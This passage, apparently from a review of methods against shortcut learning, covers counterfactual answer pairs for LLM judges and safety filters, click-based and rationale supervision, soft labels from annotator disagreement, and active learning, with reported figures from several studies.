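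*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad et al., 2026) applied the idea to classifiers that check a chatbot's answers. For each labelled answer, a language model wrote another answer to the same question, intended to receive the opposite label. The researchers kept a pair only if a second model compared the two answers correctly in both orders. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge single answers and to identify which answer in each pair met the criterion.

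Across six criteria, the average F1 score, which gives both classes equal weight, rose from 87.9 to 90.4. It rose from 89.4 to 91.3 for criminal content and from 88.6 to 89.6 for unsafe answers, the two criteria most closely related to safety. Adding the pairs made the training set up to twice as large, so some of the improvement may come from its size. To isolate the value of the pairs, researchers would need to add the same number of ordinary labelled answers instead and compare the results.

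Such pairs could also reduce false alarms in safety filters. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on filters from Astroware AI, describes writing a harmless counterpart for every narrow category of harmful request. The counterpart keeps the topic and much of the vocabulary but changes the purpose, for example from committing arson to investigating it. The smaller of its two filters had an average F1 score of 90.9 on seven benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best rival. The rivals differed in training data and design, so this comparison does not show how much the pairs helped.

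Adding examples to only one side of the pairs can also create a shortcut. For an early version of that filter, the developers translated only the harmful prompts into other languages. The filter learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence. The developers corrected this by translating both sides of each pair.

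*Safety for Whom?* (2026) tests pairs more directly, in language models that refuse harmful requests. In each pair, one prompt asks for a factual explanation of an event or institution, and the other asks the model to argue for a position on it. Training on these pairs sharply reduced mistaken refusals, and the model still refused most harmful requests. The earlier PIDS-Bench result is a reason for caution, because harmless lookalikes helped much less there on prompts from public collections.

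Faulty rewrites can introduce spurious cues into training data. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-4o was supposed to make a response safe but left the content unchanged and added a note that the scenario was fictional. If training data labelled such responses as safe, a filter could learn to accept any content that carries the note.

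Image edits fail even more often. For *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025), an image model removed whatever made a picture unsafe, such as a weapon or an insulting gesture. An automatic check rejected 72% of the edits and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest, so about 22% were usable. This left 1,510 pairs, and the researchers report that such pairs help small filters learn from fewer examples.

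All of these edits turn unsafe pictures into safe ones, so only the safe picture in each pair has passed through the image model. A filter trained only on the pairs could separate the classes by faint traces of editing. Using the same model to edit the unsafe pictures in ways that leave them unsafe would remove this cue.

### Marked words, regions and clicks

A rationale is the part of an example that an annotator marks as the reason for its label. In 2007, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko asked people to highlight rationales in documents, deleted the highlighted words to create contrasting documents, and trained classifiers to distinguish these from the originals. Kaushik and colleagues note that highlights are easier to collect than rewrites but harder to use in deep networks, where features are not neatly separated.

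In their data, when two workers rewrote the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% in the longest reviews. If highlights vary as much, one person's marks will miss many words that another would choose. Penalising a classifier for using unmarked words could then suppress core features, much as narrow rewrites do.

Annotators can draw boxes or outlines on images, or researchers can record where annotators look. Developers then train a classifier so that its heatmap stays within the marked region. This should reduce reliance on backgrounds and corner source tags, but it cannot remove a cue inside the region, such as surgical ink on a mole or a scanner's characteristic contrast.

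Ordinary labelling already produces some of this information as a by-product. In *Neglected Free Lunch*, Han, Choe and colleagues (2023) repeated the ImageNet labelling task and recorded where workers clicked on each picture they selected. Where the dataset had a box around the object, 82.9% of the clicks fell inside it.

They gave the network a second output that predicts the position of the click and trained both outputs together:

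$$\ell\big(g(f(x)),y\big)+\lambda\,\lVert h(f(x))-z\rVert$$

Here f is the shared part of the network, g predicts the class, h predicts a position, z is the recorded click and λ sets the weight of the second task. After training, developers discard h, so new pictures need no clicks.

The second task might help even if the clicks contained no information, so the researchers also trained networks to predict random positions. The table gives ResNet-50's results in per cent, except the last row, which is in percentage points.

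| Test | No position | Random positions | Real clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 77.4 | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| ObjectNet accuracy | 27.8 | 28.1 | 28.5 |
| Accuracy lost when backgrounds come from random classes | 6.3 | 5.9 | 5.6 |

Random positions account for more than half of the improvement in the last row. A larger vision transformer gained more from real clicks. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.6% to 82.5%, and its background loss fell from 6.4 to 5.6 points.

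Collecting the clicks cost about $24,000 because Han and colleagues had to repeat the labelling with one worker per picture. A new project could record the clicks as workers label the data, with no extra annotation time, so even a small improvement would compare well with paying for more labels. The project should ask workers for consent, since records of their mouse movements may reveal private information.

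### Recording disagreement

When annotators disagree, developers usually keep the majority's choice. A soft label keeps the proportions instead. If six of ten people call a boat a kayak and four call it a canoe, the label is 0.6 for kayak and 0.4 for canoe. With q as these proportions and p as the classifier's probabilities, the loss is

$$-\sum_k q_k\log p_k$$

which is lowest when p equals q. The classifier therefore has no incentive to become certain about an ambiguous picture.

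In 2019, Peterson and colleagues collected more than 500,000 judgements of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, about 50 for each. Networks trained on the resulting soft labels, which record the share of votes for each category, generalised better to pictures from other sources than networks trained on single labels. The same number of judgements could have given single labels to up to 50 times as many pictures. Collecting fewer votes per picture costs less but makes the shares noisier. If 60% of all annotators would choose a category, the share measured from ten votes has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

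Soft labels show where people are unsure, but shortcuts often fail on examples that people find easy. Everyone may agree that a duck on a lawn is a waterbird, so its soft label is the same as its ordinary label and doesn't indicate that the background could mislead a classifier.

### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning changes only which examples people label. A model is trained on a few labelled examples, and people then label the examples for which its predictions are least certain. If the background matches the bird in 95% of pictures, 200 randomly chosen pictures contain about ten exceptions. If choosing pictures by the model's uncertainty raises the share of exceptions to 25%, 200 pictures contain 50.

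In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (2022), Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues found that pretrained models needed up to five times fewer labels when they chose examples they were uncertain about than with examples chosen at random. The models tended to pick informative exceptions, such as objects on unusual backgrounds. Models without pretraining did no better than with random selection, or did worse.

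The two-feature model from the theory section suggests why a model's uncertainty can be a poor guide to which examples to ask annotators about. In that model, the exceptions are examples where the shortcut and core feature conflict. After 20 training steps, it was about 90% confident in its wrong answers on the exceptions and 94% confident in its right answers elsewhere, so its uncertainty hardly distinguished them. After 100 steps, the figures were 79% and 96%, and asking about uncertain examples would have found the exceptions much more easily.
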